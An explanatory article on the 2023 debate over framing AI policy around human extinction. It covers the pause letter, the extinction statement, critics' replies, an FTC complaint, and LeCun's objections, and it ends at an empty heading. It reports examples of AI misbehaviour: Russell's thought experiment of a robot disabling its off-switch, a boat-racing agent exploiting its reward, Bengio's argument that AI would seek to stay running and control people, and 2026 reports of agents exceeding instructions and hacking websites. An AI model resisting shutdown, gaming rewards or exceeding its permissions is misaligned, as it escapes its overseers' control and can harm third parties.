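# Appeals to governments in 2023 against focusing AI policy on human extinction

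## The extinction warnings of 2023 and the groups that answered them

In 2023 several of the best-known computer scientists, along with the heads of the companies that build the most capable AI systems, told governments that AI might cause human extinction. OpenAI had released its chatbot ChatGPT the previous November, and officials in Washington, London and Brussels were deciding how to regulate the technology. Other people told the same officials that extinction was the wrong basis for policy. Some of these critics thought the danger was imaginary, while others thought that talk of it drew attention away from discrimination, surveillance and exploitation that were already happening. The main government documents that both sides hoped to influence were President Joe Biden's Executive Order on AI, issued on 30 October 2023, and the Bletchley Declaration, which countries at a British summit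 agreed to two days later.

### The pause letter and the extinction statement

The first warning was *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The pause letter, as it soon became known, was dated 22 March and called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight days earlier. The letter said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. During the pause, developers and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, and outside auditors would check that systems built under them were "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

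The letter combined several kinds of worry. Its signatories asked whether machines should flood the news with propaganda and automate away fulfilling jobs, and in the same paragraph whether humanity should risk "loss of control of our civilization". The first footnote cites "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the harms of language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues. Within days, they published a reply attacking the letter. When Fortune (2023) reported on the letter on 29 March, it had more than 1,100 signatories, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award (computing's highest honour), and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, also signed. The letter had 27,565 signatories by 5 May and more than 30,000 a year later, according to Aguirre (2024) in *The Pause Letter*. Not all signatories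 feared extinction. Many signed because they thought companies were releasing poorly understood models too fast, and did not expect an actual pause.

The second warning, published on 30 May by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, was a single sentence of 22 words. The *Statement on AI Risk* says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be "a global priority", alongside other dangers to whole societies such as pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) counted more than 350 signatories on the day. They included Bengio; Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, who had just left Google; and the chief executives of the three leading laboratories: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that no leader from Meta had signed.

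Altman had criticised the pause letter for lacking technical detail about where a pause was needed. The new statement had no detail at all, and Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*, suspected that it appealed to company heads because they could advertise the power of their technology without accepting any limit on what they did next. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Meyer that the statement was short because the main message can get lost in a longer text and "people might object to small details". A post announcing the release, *Statement on AI Extinction*, gave the aim as bringing extinction risk further into the "overton window", the range of ideas that people can discuss in public without seeming cranks, and the statement quickly did so.

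### Why heads of government took notice

Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, shared the statement on Twitter the day it appeared and told broadcasters that his government was "looking very carefully" at the risk (STV News, *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*). He explained his reasons most fully in October, in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023). He quoted the statement in full and conceded that loss of control over AI was the most unlikely of the dangers he had listed, and that some experts thought it would never happen. But he argued that the consequences would be so serious that leaders had to act when "so many of the biggest developers of this technology themselves warn" of them. His argument rests on the size of the possible loss and the standing of the people giving the warning, and does not depend on an estimate of how likely the loss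 is.

On 24 May, six days before the statement came out, Sunak met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei in private. According to the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), they discussed risks ranging from disinformation and national security to "existential threats". Within days, according to The Irish Times' *Sunak’s AI adviser warns tech could help produce killer weapons* (2023), his adviser Matt Clifford similarly said that without global regulation there could be "very powerful" systems that humans would struggle to control.

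The White House responded more coolly. On 30 March a reporter asked the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, about the pause letter and about the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's prediction that everyone on Earth would die. She laughed at the reporter's delivery and, as Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* reports, referred him to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding document that the White House had published in October 2022. Five days later Biden (2023), in *Remarks by President Biden in Meeting with the President's Council of Advisors*, spoke of rights, privacy, bias and disinformation, and of risks to the economy and national security. By June he had moved slightly towards the warnings. Biden (2023), in *Commencement Address at the United States Air Force Academy*, told the cadets that some of the scientists he had met were "very worried that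 AI can actually overtake human thinking and planning", but he kept the phrase "existential threat" for climate change. Musto (2023), in *Biden says artificial intelligence scientists worried about tech overtaking human thinking*, reported that Biden's security spokesman, John Kirby, said the government took AI risk "extremely seriously" and spoke of both the promise and the peril of AI.

### Two framings and the laws they lead to

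Under the extinction framing, the main purpose of AI policy is to prevent AI from destroying humanity or causing a comparable catastrophe. The present-harms agenda is the demand that policy deal first with damage AI already does, such as discrimination, surveillance, labour exploitation and disinformation.

A laboratory might train a model far more capable than GPT-4 that pursues a goal its makers did not intend and that they can no longer correct or switch off. Nobody could sue for damages afterwards, so a law against this would have to apply before the model is released, perhaps before it exists, and would single out models by their power. Governments would track who owns very large computing clusters and require safety tests or a licence for training above some threshold. The pause letter's policies include tracking highly capable systems and "large pools of computational capability".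 In May 2023 Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI also proposed an international authority modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites.

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, for theft because face-recognition software had matched his driving-licence photograph to a still from a shop's camera. He was innocent. A law to prevent such cases would regulate how the software is used, and the size of the model would hardly matter. It might forbid arrests based on a match alone, or make the police department liable. The Blueprint's five principles are safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and human alternatives. They fit Williams's case closely, and would mean testing the software on darker faces, telling suspects that a computer identified them, and having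 a person check the match before any arrest.

A threshold set at GPT-4's level would miss the software that misidentified Williams. So would the pause. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that the call did not extend to systems already on the market. A ban on police face recognition, in turn, would do nothing about a future model that escapes its makers' control. Some measures serve both purposes, including independent auditing and liability for harm, which the pause letter asks for. Hendrycks insisted in the press release that existing harms also needed attention, and he told reporters that regulators could manage both. His critics doubted it. Legislators have limited time and regulators have limited staff, and both tend to go to the top priority.

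The extinction framing does not always lead to strict laws. Sunak accepted the warning but declined in the same speech to "rush to regulate", asking how anyone could write sensible laws for something not yet understood. Instead, he offered a government institute to test new models.

### Three groups of objectors

AI ethics researchers had spent years documenting bias and other faults in working systems. Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, answered the extinction statement within hours. In a tweet that Goudarzi quotes, she wrote that the "AI bros" were shouting about a monster to distract people from data theft, wasted energy, bias and the pollution of the information supply. Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League and known for her studies of error in face recognition, belonged to the same camp. These researchers wanted binding rules on companies,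 and they objected that the extinction framing let companies pose as guardians against a hypothetical danger while escaping responsibility for real ones.

Some scientists and investors objected instead that the danger was unreal or exaggerated. Yann LeCun, chief AI scientist at Meta, disagreed with Hinton and Bengio, with whom he had shared a Turing Award. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen thought the fear was irrational and the benefits of AI enormous. Many of these critics also suspected regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules that govern them. On this view, leading laboratories were spreading fear so that licences and safety tests would burden smaller competitors and anyone who gave models away for free.

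Civil-rights, labour and consumer organisations approached the question from the perspective of people on whom others use AI. At a White House session on 30 June, union leaders raised risks to jobs, physical and mental health, privacy and civil rights, according to the White House (2023). Two weeks later, Vice President Kamala Harris met a wider group that included Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation. Shuler told theGrio that she was pleased to hear officials acknowledge the urgency (*VP Harris meets with leaders on AI and civil rights concerns*, 2023). The White House's *Readout of Vice President Harris's Meeting* (2023) records that Harris rejected the "false choice" between innovation and protecting the public.

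All three groups told governments not to organise policy around extinction, but they gave conflicting advice about what to do next. Bender and the unions wanted more regulation of AI companies, and soon, while Andreessen wanted much less. LeCun accepted rules for particular products but opposed rules on research and development, which any law to prevent loss of control would have to regulate.

### How the arguments travelled

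Open letters were the most visible route into government, and their influence came from who signed them. Testimony was another route. Altman testified to a Senate subcommittee on 16 May and called for licensing of powerful models, and a House of Lords committee later took evidence on large language models. Senator Chuck Schumer also held the AI Insight Forums, nine closed sessions for US senators that were something between a hearing and a private meeting.

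Biden administration officials often held private meetings about AI. Company heads came to the White House on 4 May, and the White House (2023) described that meeting as part of a wider effort that also included advocates and civil-rights organisations. On 20 June Biden met a group in San Francisco that included "some of Big Tech's loudest critics", according to the Los Angeles Times' *In San Francisco, Biden says AI has ‘enormous promise’* (2023). The American Presidency Project (2023) lists Buolamwini among those present, along with Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology, who had signed the pause letter. Tristan Harris told KALW (2023) that they had discussed false identifications by face recognition. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *CDT CEO Joins Vice President Harris Roundtable on AI* (2023) gives its chief executive's remarks to Vice President Harris on 12 July. On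 21 July Biden thanked executives of seven companies (Office of the Federal Register, *Remarks on Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). Official summaries of such meetings show who had access to officials, but they seldom show whether anybody changed their mind.

Working inside an administration was the least visible route. Clifford advised Sunak, and staff of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy had written the Blueprint before either warning appeared.

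| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 March 2023 | Date of the pause letter |
| 31 March | Bender, Gebru and colleagues replied to it |
| 4 May | Biden and Harris met heads of AI companies |
| 16 May | Altman testified in the US Senate |
| 24 May | Sunak met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei |
| 30 May | The Center for AI Safety released the extinction statement |
| 20 June | Biden met researchers and critics in San Francisco |
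| 30 June | White House officials heard union leaders |
| 12 July | Harris met civil-rights, labour and consumer groups |
| 21 July | Seven companies made voluntary safety commitments to Biden |
| 13 September | Schumer held the first AI Insight Forum |
| 26 October | Sunak announced an AI Safety Institute |
| 30 October | Biden signed the Executive Order; British unions and rights groups wrote to Sunak |
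| 31 October | Mozilla published a letter defending open AI models |
| 1 November | Harris spoke in London; governments agreed the Bletchley Declaration |
| 6 December | Schumer held the last forums |
| 2 February 2024 | The House of Lords committee published its report |

### What counts as evidence of influence

A campaign that precedes a law did not necessarily cause it. Three kinds of evidence help show whether it did. The campaigners must have made their demand before the official text appeared, and preferably before the government had committed itself. The text should also contain their language or, better, their provisions, especially unusual details that nobody else requested. Finally, the people who drafted the text may say what influenced them, though such accounts can be unreliable because drafters tend to want to please their allies, and campaigners tend to claim credit.

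On 13 September, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, read the extinction statement aloud to the European Parliament. In the same speech, *2023 State of the Union Address* (von der Leyen, 2023), she went on to recommend the EU's AI Act (which the Commission had proposed in 2021), an international scientific panel like the one on climate change, and access to supercomputers for start-ups. Although she quoted the statement, none of these measures could have come from its text, because it contains no policy.

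The Blueprint makes it similarly hard to trace the influence of the rights groups. An American text of late 2023 that requires protection from algorithmic discrimination may reflect the letters those groups sent that summer, or its drafters may have copied the Blueprint, which the White House had published a year earlier. In his October speech, Sunak himself gave the developers' warnings as a reason to act. But the £100 million he cited for his AI taskforce already appears in the government's account of the meeting of 24 May, so the extinction statement, which came later, cannot explain it.

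## The Stochastic Parrots authors' reply to the pause letter

The Future of Life Institute released the pause letter, dated 22 March, on 28 March. Three days later, four researchers whose work it cited replied on the website of the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Timnit Gebru had set up in 2021 after leaving Google. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) argued that the harms of "so-called AI" were real, present and caused by the acts of people and corporations. They wanted regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. Gebru and Emily Bender wrote the statement with Angelina McMillan-Major of the University of Washington and Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

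### The paper behind the statement

The four had published "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" in March 2021, before most people had heard of language models. Such a model learns from a huge collection of text which words tend to follow others, and writes by repeatedly predicting the next word. They argued that the model strings together likely sequences of words without any reference to what they mean. This makes it a parrot, and it is "stochastic" because its choice of words is partly random. Readers supply the meaning themselves because they assume there is a mind behind fluent language.

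The paper also warned that training large models used a lot of energy, and that text gathered from the web carried the prejudices of the groups who write most of it. Developers were collecting more text than anyone could check, which the paper called "documentation debt". Once a dataset is undocumented and too large to document afterwards, nobody can trace a harm back to its source. Gebru and Mitchell led an AI ethics team at Google when they worked on the paper, and managers there wanted it withdrawn or the employees' names removed. Gebru left in December 2020. She says Google fired her, while Google says it accepted her resignation. The company fired Mitchell two months later. Some contributors removed their names, which is why the statement's title refers to "listed authors".

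The pause letter cites the paper in support of its opening claim, that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks to society and humanity. The paper was one of 12 works in the letter's notes, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. It supports only part of that claim. It documents risks to society, but it denies that language models have anything like human intelligence, and treats the belief that they do as one of the dangers.

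### Three harms and a list of demands

Gebru and colleagues wrote that the letter addressed none of the harms already under way. They named three: the exploitation of workers and "massive data theft" to make products that profit a handful of companies; the rapid spread of synthetic media, which reproduces oppression and damages the supply of information; and the concentration of power in a few hands, which worsens inequality.

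Gebru and colleagues overstated their case when they wrote that the pause letter addresses none of the ongoing harms from AI. Its signatories ask whether machines should flood the news with propaganda, and they propose, among other measures, watermarking (a hidden signal that lets software recognise generated text or images) and provenance systems, which record where a file came from. Gebru and colleagues endorsed both measures, noting that they had proposed them in 2021. They also agreed with the letter's complaint about concentrated power, that decisions about AI "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". But the letter does not mention the people who label training data for low pay, or the artists whose work companies took without asking.

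Their own demands concerned products and the companies that sell them. They wanted people always to be able to tell when they are looking at synthetic media, and companies to document and disclose their training data and the architecture (network design) of their models. OpenAI had just declined to publish either for GPT-4, citing competition and safety. Another demand was that builders be accountable for what their systems produce and responsible for making tools safe before anyone uses them. These demands applied regardless of how powerful a model was, and a six-month pause in training would not have met any of them.

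The statement's last demand was that the people most affected by AI have a say. Its examples include migrants at "digital border walls", workers with post-traumatic stress from filtering the output of generative systems, and gig workers struggling to pay their bills. Gebru and colleagues did not want academics to decide for everyone either, because many academics depend on Silicon Valley for money. They did not address the statement to a particular government, and it spread mainly through the press, though Mitchell later spoke to senators at one of the AI Insight Forums.

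### Hype and responsibility

Gebru and colleagues accused the letter of "fearmongering and AI hype". Warning that a product might end civilisation also advertises its power, and they thought such language lured people into trusting ChatGPT's output. An employer who believes that a chatbot is close to human intelligence may let it reject job applicants, which it does badly. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) had made a similar objection two days earlier in *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*. They agreed that misinformation, safety and effects on labour were real risks, "but not in the way the letter implies". Sameer Singh, a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine, shared his colleagues' worries but did not sign. He told Murray (2023) that the models were "misleadingly intelligent", good enough for companies to deploy widely but less reliable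 than they looked.

The Future of Life Institute answered the charge of hype on the day the statement appeared. It argued that current systems already matched people at a wide variety of tasks, that many leading scientists thought far more general systems were achievable, and that no known law of nature ruled them out. It conceded that it might be wrong, but thought the consequences of being right were too serious to ignore. To readers who thought general intelligence was a fantasy, it replied that a system could be dangerous without being intelligent in any human sense. In 2022, researchers had shown that a model built to design medicines could design new biochemical weapons instead.

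Events have since weakened the description of these risks as "imagined". Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) reports that by September 2026 AI companies had disclosed cases of their agents exceeding human instructions, getting onto the internet and hacking other organisations' websites. These incidents do not refute the 2021 paper's account of meaning, because software can do this whether or not it understands anything, but they show that a system can be hard to control without having a mind. The idea that the warnings worked as advertising also fits the pause letter poorly, because the letter asked the leading laboratories to stop what they were doing and their chief executives did not sign it. The idea fits the extinction statement better, because those executives signed it.

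The statement's argument about agency is more precise. Gebru and colleagues wrote that talk of "powerful digital minds" misplaces agency, and that "accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders". The pause letter describes minds that not even their creators can "understand, predict, or reliably control", and a company's lawyers could argue from this that nobody is to blame for what nobody could have predicted. But the same description could also support a claim of negligence, since an engineer who sells a bridge without knowing whether it will stand is negligent. Several people who signed the letter took that view, including the robot ethicist Alan Winfield, who called the state of the field "just bad engineering". The letter itself did not excuse the builders either, since its demands included liability for harm caused by AI.

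The two sides differed more deeply over why companies were racing. The institute believed that the laboratories wanted to pause but feared losing ground to competitors, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve the pressure. Gebru and colleagues answered that the race was "not a preordained path" but a series of decisions that companies made for profit. If the institute is right, rivals need a way to stop together, whereas if Gebru and colleagues are right, governments need to make racing illegal or expensive. A binding law would do both because it would apply to every competitor at once. The voluntary pause that the letter first asked for would help only if the companies wanted to stop.

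### The charge of longtermism

Gebru and colleagues traced the letter's priorities to "a dangerous ideology called longtermism". Longtermists hold that improving the far future is a key moral priority, largely because so many people might live in it. If ten trillion people could be born should humanity survive, cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million would save ten million lives in expectation. A strict longtermist would rank that above most things a government could do for people alive today. The statement describes the Future of Life Institute as a longtermist organisation, broadly aligned with a vision of enhanced "posthumans" who colonise space and create trillions of digital people.

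That week, Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter* reported that many of the campaign's organisers and supporters subscribed to longtermism, which critics traced to the eugenics movement. In a footnote, Gebru and colleagues objected that the pause letter listed eugenics among technologies with "potentially catastrophic" effects that society has paused. They said the harm eugenics had done since the 19th century was real rather than potential. Reuters noted that the Musk Foundation was a major donor to the institute.

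The charge is weak as an argument about the risk itself, because fear of extinction does not require longtermism. About eight billion people are alive, so a one per cent chance of killing them all amounts to 80 million expected deaths, even without counting future people. The charge works better as an argument about priorities, because an organisation that ranked the far future first would have little reason to use its influence against biased hiring software. The institute denied neglecting such problems. In its reply, it called discrimination, misinformation, the concentration of economic power and effects on labour deeply concerning. It also said that it had supported the EU's AI Act and action against misleading claims about AI by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency.

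*Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) gives some evidence on whether the signatories shared the institute's outlook. Struckman and Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked early signatories why they had signed. They emailed 143 people, including the first hundred with public addresses and nearly all the early signatories from MIT, got 37 responses and spoke to 21 signatories. Almost none had much hope of a pause, and a large majority did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter describe. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought the request and the reasons were both wrong, but saw that the letter could have public impact.

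The respondents' own worries often overlapped with those in the Stochastic Parrots statement, and included misinformation, lost jobs and the power of a few companies. Winfield was angry about the treatment of content moderators in Kenya, and Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, wanted regulators to be able to inspect training data. Only a few put extinction first, including the software researcher James Koppel, who argued that even a one per cent chance of wiping out humanity was reason enough not to build such systems.

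The sample is small and, as Struckman and Kupiec admit, biased. Three-quarters of the people they wrote to did not contribute, and signatories with mixed feelings may have been the keenest to explain themselves. The paper was coursework and was not peer reviewed, though Communications of the ACM later published a short version. Even so, its findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that the letter's supporters belonged to one ideological movement. Gebru and colleagues aimed that charge at the institute and did not quite extend it to the signatories, but they were "dismayed" that so many computing professionals had signed. The institute's staff had written the text in consultation with Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI organisations, and the other signatories saw it only when asked to sign. A longtermist organisation could well have drafted a letter that mostly non-longtermists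 signed.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

The statement's most influential argument was that it is "dangerous to distract ourselves" with fantasies of utopia or apocalypse. The editors of *Nature* made the same argument in June 2023, urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to that editorial, argues that existential risk deserves attention because a large enough danger warrants it even at low probability. That may be true, but it does not settle whether the attention also does harm. Talk of extinction might make the public care less about bias or lost jobs. It might also use up officials' time, research money and newspaper space, even if public concern about those problems does not change.

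In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested how such narratives affect the public. The two political scientists at the University of Zurich ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. They registered their hypotheses in advance so that they could not choose them to fit the data. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short lead text, about AI as an existential threat. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' texts would differ in content but not in tone.

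Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. If talk of extinction distracts people from immediate harms, those who read the existential headlines should rate those harms lower than the control group does.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Change after existential headlines | Adjusted p-value |
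|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | +0.18 (5-point scale) | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | +0.12 (5-point scale) | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | +0.14 (10-point scale) | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | +0.36 (10-point scale) | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | +0.07 (10-point scale) | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | −0.42 (10-point scale) | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | +0.11 (10-point scale) | 0.67 |

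The p-values are adjusted for the number of hypotheses tested, and researchers usually take a value below 0.05 as a sign that a difference is more than luck. Six of the seven changes are the opposite of what distraction would predict, though only one is statistically clear. The exception, a drop in perceived impact in Study 2, narrowly misses the threshold and did not recur in Study 3, the largest study. The existential headlines raised belief that AI could cause catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. Participants in every group of Study 3 still thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

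This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people stop caring about bias and misinformation. It is weaker evidence about the effect of years of such headlines, because participants read theirs once and answered straight away, and by 2024 many people in the control group must already have heard that AI might end the world. Participants could also rate every danger as serious, whereas a parliamentary committee with limited time has to choose between them. Hoes and Gilardi did not measure what officials did. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, nevertheless treats the result as proof that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". Gilardi drew a milder conclusion, telling the University of Zurich that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'". A test of the effect on governments would have to count provisions in laws,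 jobs in agencies and research grants before and after the warnings.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) suggest that extinction may be a poor way to hold the public's attention. They argue that campaigns built on it have not produced lasting mobilisation, and that concern rises more when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh has tried to reconcile the two camps in theory. She distinguishes a decisive catastrophe, in which a very capable system overpowers humanity, from an accumulative one, in which many smaller harms gradually weaken societies until a shock causes them to collapse. On the accumulative account, disinformation and the concentration of power, two of the problems in the 2023 statement, are part of the existential risk.

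### The complaint to the Federal Trade Commission

The day before Gebru and colleagues published their statement, a non-profit in Washington tried to use existing law against OpenAI. The Center for AI and Digital Policy's *In the Matter of OpenAI* (2023) is a 46-page complaint to the FTC, dated 30 March. The FTC can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs, and a company deceives when it makes claims without a reasonable basis. The center therefore had to put worries about AI in those terms, for instance by presenting what engineers called hallucinations as deception. Its best evidence was OpenAI's own report on GPT-4, in which the company admitted that the model could reproduce "harmful stereotypical and demeaning associations" about marginalised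 groups. The center argued that OpenAI had released the product fully aware of such risks. Gebru and colleagues set out the same principle a day later, writing that builders must be held responsible for what they build.

The complaint also shows how little the quarrel between the camps mattered to some campaigners. In it, the center quotes the 2021 paper on undocumented training data and also cites the pause letter, which its president, Marc Rotenberg, had signed. It credits Gebru's earlier work as the origin of the call for a moratorium, which she was about to reject in public. It concedes that existential risk "falls outside the realm of the FTC's legal authority" but still quotes Russell on the subject. It also slightly misdescribes the pause letter as a call to suspend the deployment of models such as GPT-4, though the signatories asked only for a halt to training more powerful ones.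 The center itself asked the FTC to halt further commercial releases of GPT, require independent assessments, set up a public system for reporting incidents and write rules for the whole generative AI market. Meyer (2023), in *OpenAI's ChatGPT faces U.S. FTC complaint*, described the filing as part of a coordinated push by civil-society groups on both sides of the Atlantic.

In July the FTC opened an investigation into OpenAI and sent it a civil investigative demand, which works much like a subpoena. The *Washington Post* reported this on 13 July. The demand, as quoted in Akin Gump's *Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Opens Investigation into OpenAI* (2023), concerned "unfair or deceptive privacy or data security practices" and harm to consumers, including to their reputations. Logan (2023), in *FTC Launches Investigation into OpenAI*, notes that the center had supplemented its complaint on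 10 July, three days before the report. The FTC is unlikely to have drafted its demand in that time, so the March complaint is more likely than the supplement to have prompted the investigation. There may also have been other causes. Several class actions over privacy and intellectual property had been filed against OpenAI in the previous month, and the FTC had been warning AI companies for some time that it might hold them to account.

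The investigation did not bring what the center had asked for. GPT-4 stayed on sale, and the FTC appears to have made no public finding against OpenAI. Another privacy group, EPIC, filed its own complaint in October 2024, building on the FTC's earlier inquiries. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan told the FTC to review every investigation begun under Biden to ensure that none advanced theories of liability that "unduly burden AI innovation" (Holland & Knight, 2026).

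By September 2026 the FTC was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies over dangers to consumers, and in October it subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* (Washenko, 2026). No public evidence connects this inquiry to the 2023 complaint. It followed the companies' disclosures about agents that had exceeded their instructions, a problem much closer to the fears expressed in the pause letter than to biased training data. In 2023 the center had also asked the FTC to apply norms relevant to such a case, including a 2018 guideline that obliges any institution to shut down an AI system once human control of it is no longer possible.

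## Yann LeCun and other scientists who rejected the extinction warnings

Yann LeCun agreed with "Stochastic Parrots" that people overrated language models, but he drew almost the opposite policy conclusion, that governments should stay out of AI research. LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist and a professor at New York University, and he had shared the Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on deep learning, the method behind modern AI. Unlike them, he did not sign the extinction statement, and The Decoder noted his absence in *Existential risk* on the day the statement came out. Two weeks later he told journalists in Paris that the idea of accidentally creating a superintelligence that escapes human control was "just preposterous" (Kahn 2023, *Meta’s chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers ‘preposterous’*).

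### Why LeCun thought the fear was mistaken

LeCun's case starts from the fact that language models are autoregressive, meaning that each word they produce becomes part of the text from which they predict the next. In a talk at New York University in March 2023, he argued that if each word has a probability e of leading the answer astray, and the model can never get back on track, an answer of n words is correct with probability (1 − e)^n. At an error rate of one per cent, a 100-word answer is correct 37 per cent of the time, and a 500-word answer less than one per cent of the time. LeCun concluded that making the models larger could not fix this. But the formula does not apply to a model that notices and corrects its own mistakes, so his argument depends heavily on the assumption that models cannot do so.

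He also thought that text teaches a machine too little about the physical world. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, made the same point to Rudyard Griffiths of the Canadian magazine *The Hub*. She said that people learn from infancy how things work by acting on them, and that much of this knowledge never gets written down. In June 2023 Meta released an image model, I-JEPA, as a first step towards LeCun's alternative. It learns by predicting an abstract description of the hidden parts of a picture instead of every pixel. LeCun bet Griffiths that autoregressive models would disappear within five years, replaced by systems that could reason and plan.

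LeCun told Griffiths that ChatGPT and similar models were "intrinsically unsafe", and that they would still be unsafe if somebody reached human-level intelligence by scaling them up. He was calm about extinction because he did not believe that scaling would achieve this. He thought people who feared catastrophe were extrapolating from a technology with no future.

LeCun argued that whatever replaced language models would arrive gradually, because engineers would have to build it on purpose. They would begin with machines much less intelligent than people and run them in a sandbox, a sealed computing environment where a faulty program can do no damage. He compared asking in 2023 how to make superhuman AI safe to asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had built one. If a safe design proved impossible, he said, people would give up, as they had with the nuclear-powered cars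 of the 1950s.

LeCun also denied that an intelligent machine would want power. He told Griffiths that humans, baboons and chimpanzees seek dominance because they evolved in social hierarchies, whereas orangutans have no such desire. He argued that a machine would have only the drives its makers gave it, and that its makers would design it to be subservient.

He had sketched how to do this in a 2022 position paper. The machine he described uses a world model to predict the results of each course of action it could take. A cost function scores each predicted outcome, and the machine picks the actions with the lowest total score. Some terms in the function measure progress on the task, and others are guardrails that the designers fix in advance. A household robot, for instance, could give a very high score to any plan in which it hits a person. Users could not talk the machine out of these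 guardrails, as they often can with a chatbot's training, because the guardrails are built into its planning. LeCun admitted to Griffiths that nobody had built such a system, "so we don't know if it works", but said a moment later that he had a solution and was therefore not worried.

### Replies from Bengio, Russell and others

Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, debated LeCun and Mitchell in Toronto on 22 June. Two-thirds of the audience already thought that AI research posed an existential threat. Bengio told Griffiths that a machine does not need an instinct for domination to become dangerous, because staying in operation and controlling its surroundings, including people, would help it achieve almost any goal. He added that designers find it very hard to state exactly what they want, and that a capable system could greatly amplify a small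 mismatch.

In a public Facebook exchange in 2019, Stuart Russell gave LeCun the example of a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. There is some probability p that a person will switch it off on the way, and the robot has a button that disables the person. It succeeds with probability 1 − p if it leaves the button alone and always succeeds if it presses it, so its best plan is to press the button, however small p is. LeCun replied that this would matter only if people clever enough to build superintelligence were stupid enough to give it such an objective without safeguards.

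LeCun is right that a designer who foresees the button can penalize pressing it, but Russell's concern is the buttons nobody foresees. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who testified beside LeCun in the Senate in September 2023, gave a small, real example. An OpenAI program trained to race a boat in a video game learned to circle and hit the same targets repeatedly because this scored more points than finishing the race. Its designers were not stupid, but they had specified the reward wrongly. A sandbox catches such mistakes as long as the system behaves the same way inside and outside it.

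Tegmark warned that people could lose most of their control to AI whatever its motives, because companies, armies and governments that let AI make their decisions may outcompete those that do not. LeCun's claim about orangutans does not address this danger, but Mitchell replied that she saw no evidence that AI would become autonomous enough, and that society's many layers of institutions protect it from sudden shocks. She thought deliberate misuse was the only plausible route to catastrophe, though she doubted that too.

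On misuse, LeCun argued that good people outnumber bad ones, are better funded and would have more powerful AI. He cited social media companies' use of AI to remove terrorist propaganda. In a post that DailyAI quotes, Hinton mocked this reasoning by proposing to "open source nuclear weapons too", since the good guys would always have bigger ones. LeCun's example works because a filter that misses one post in a hundred is still useful, but missing a single engineered virus could be disastrous.

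Bengio and LeCun disagreed about whether anyone could write useful rules for human-level or superhuman AI before it existed. They differed least about when it would arrive. Bengio did not know whether superhuman AI was three or thirty years away, but thought either was a reason to start preparing, given how slowly governments had acted on climate change. LeCun would soon tell senators that human-level systems might be a decade or two off.

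### LeCun's testimony to the Senate

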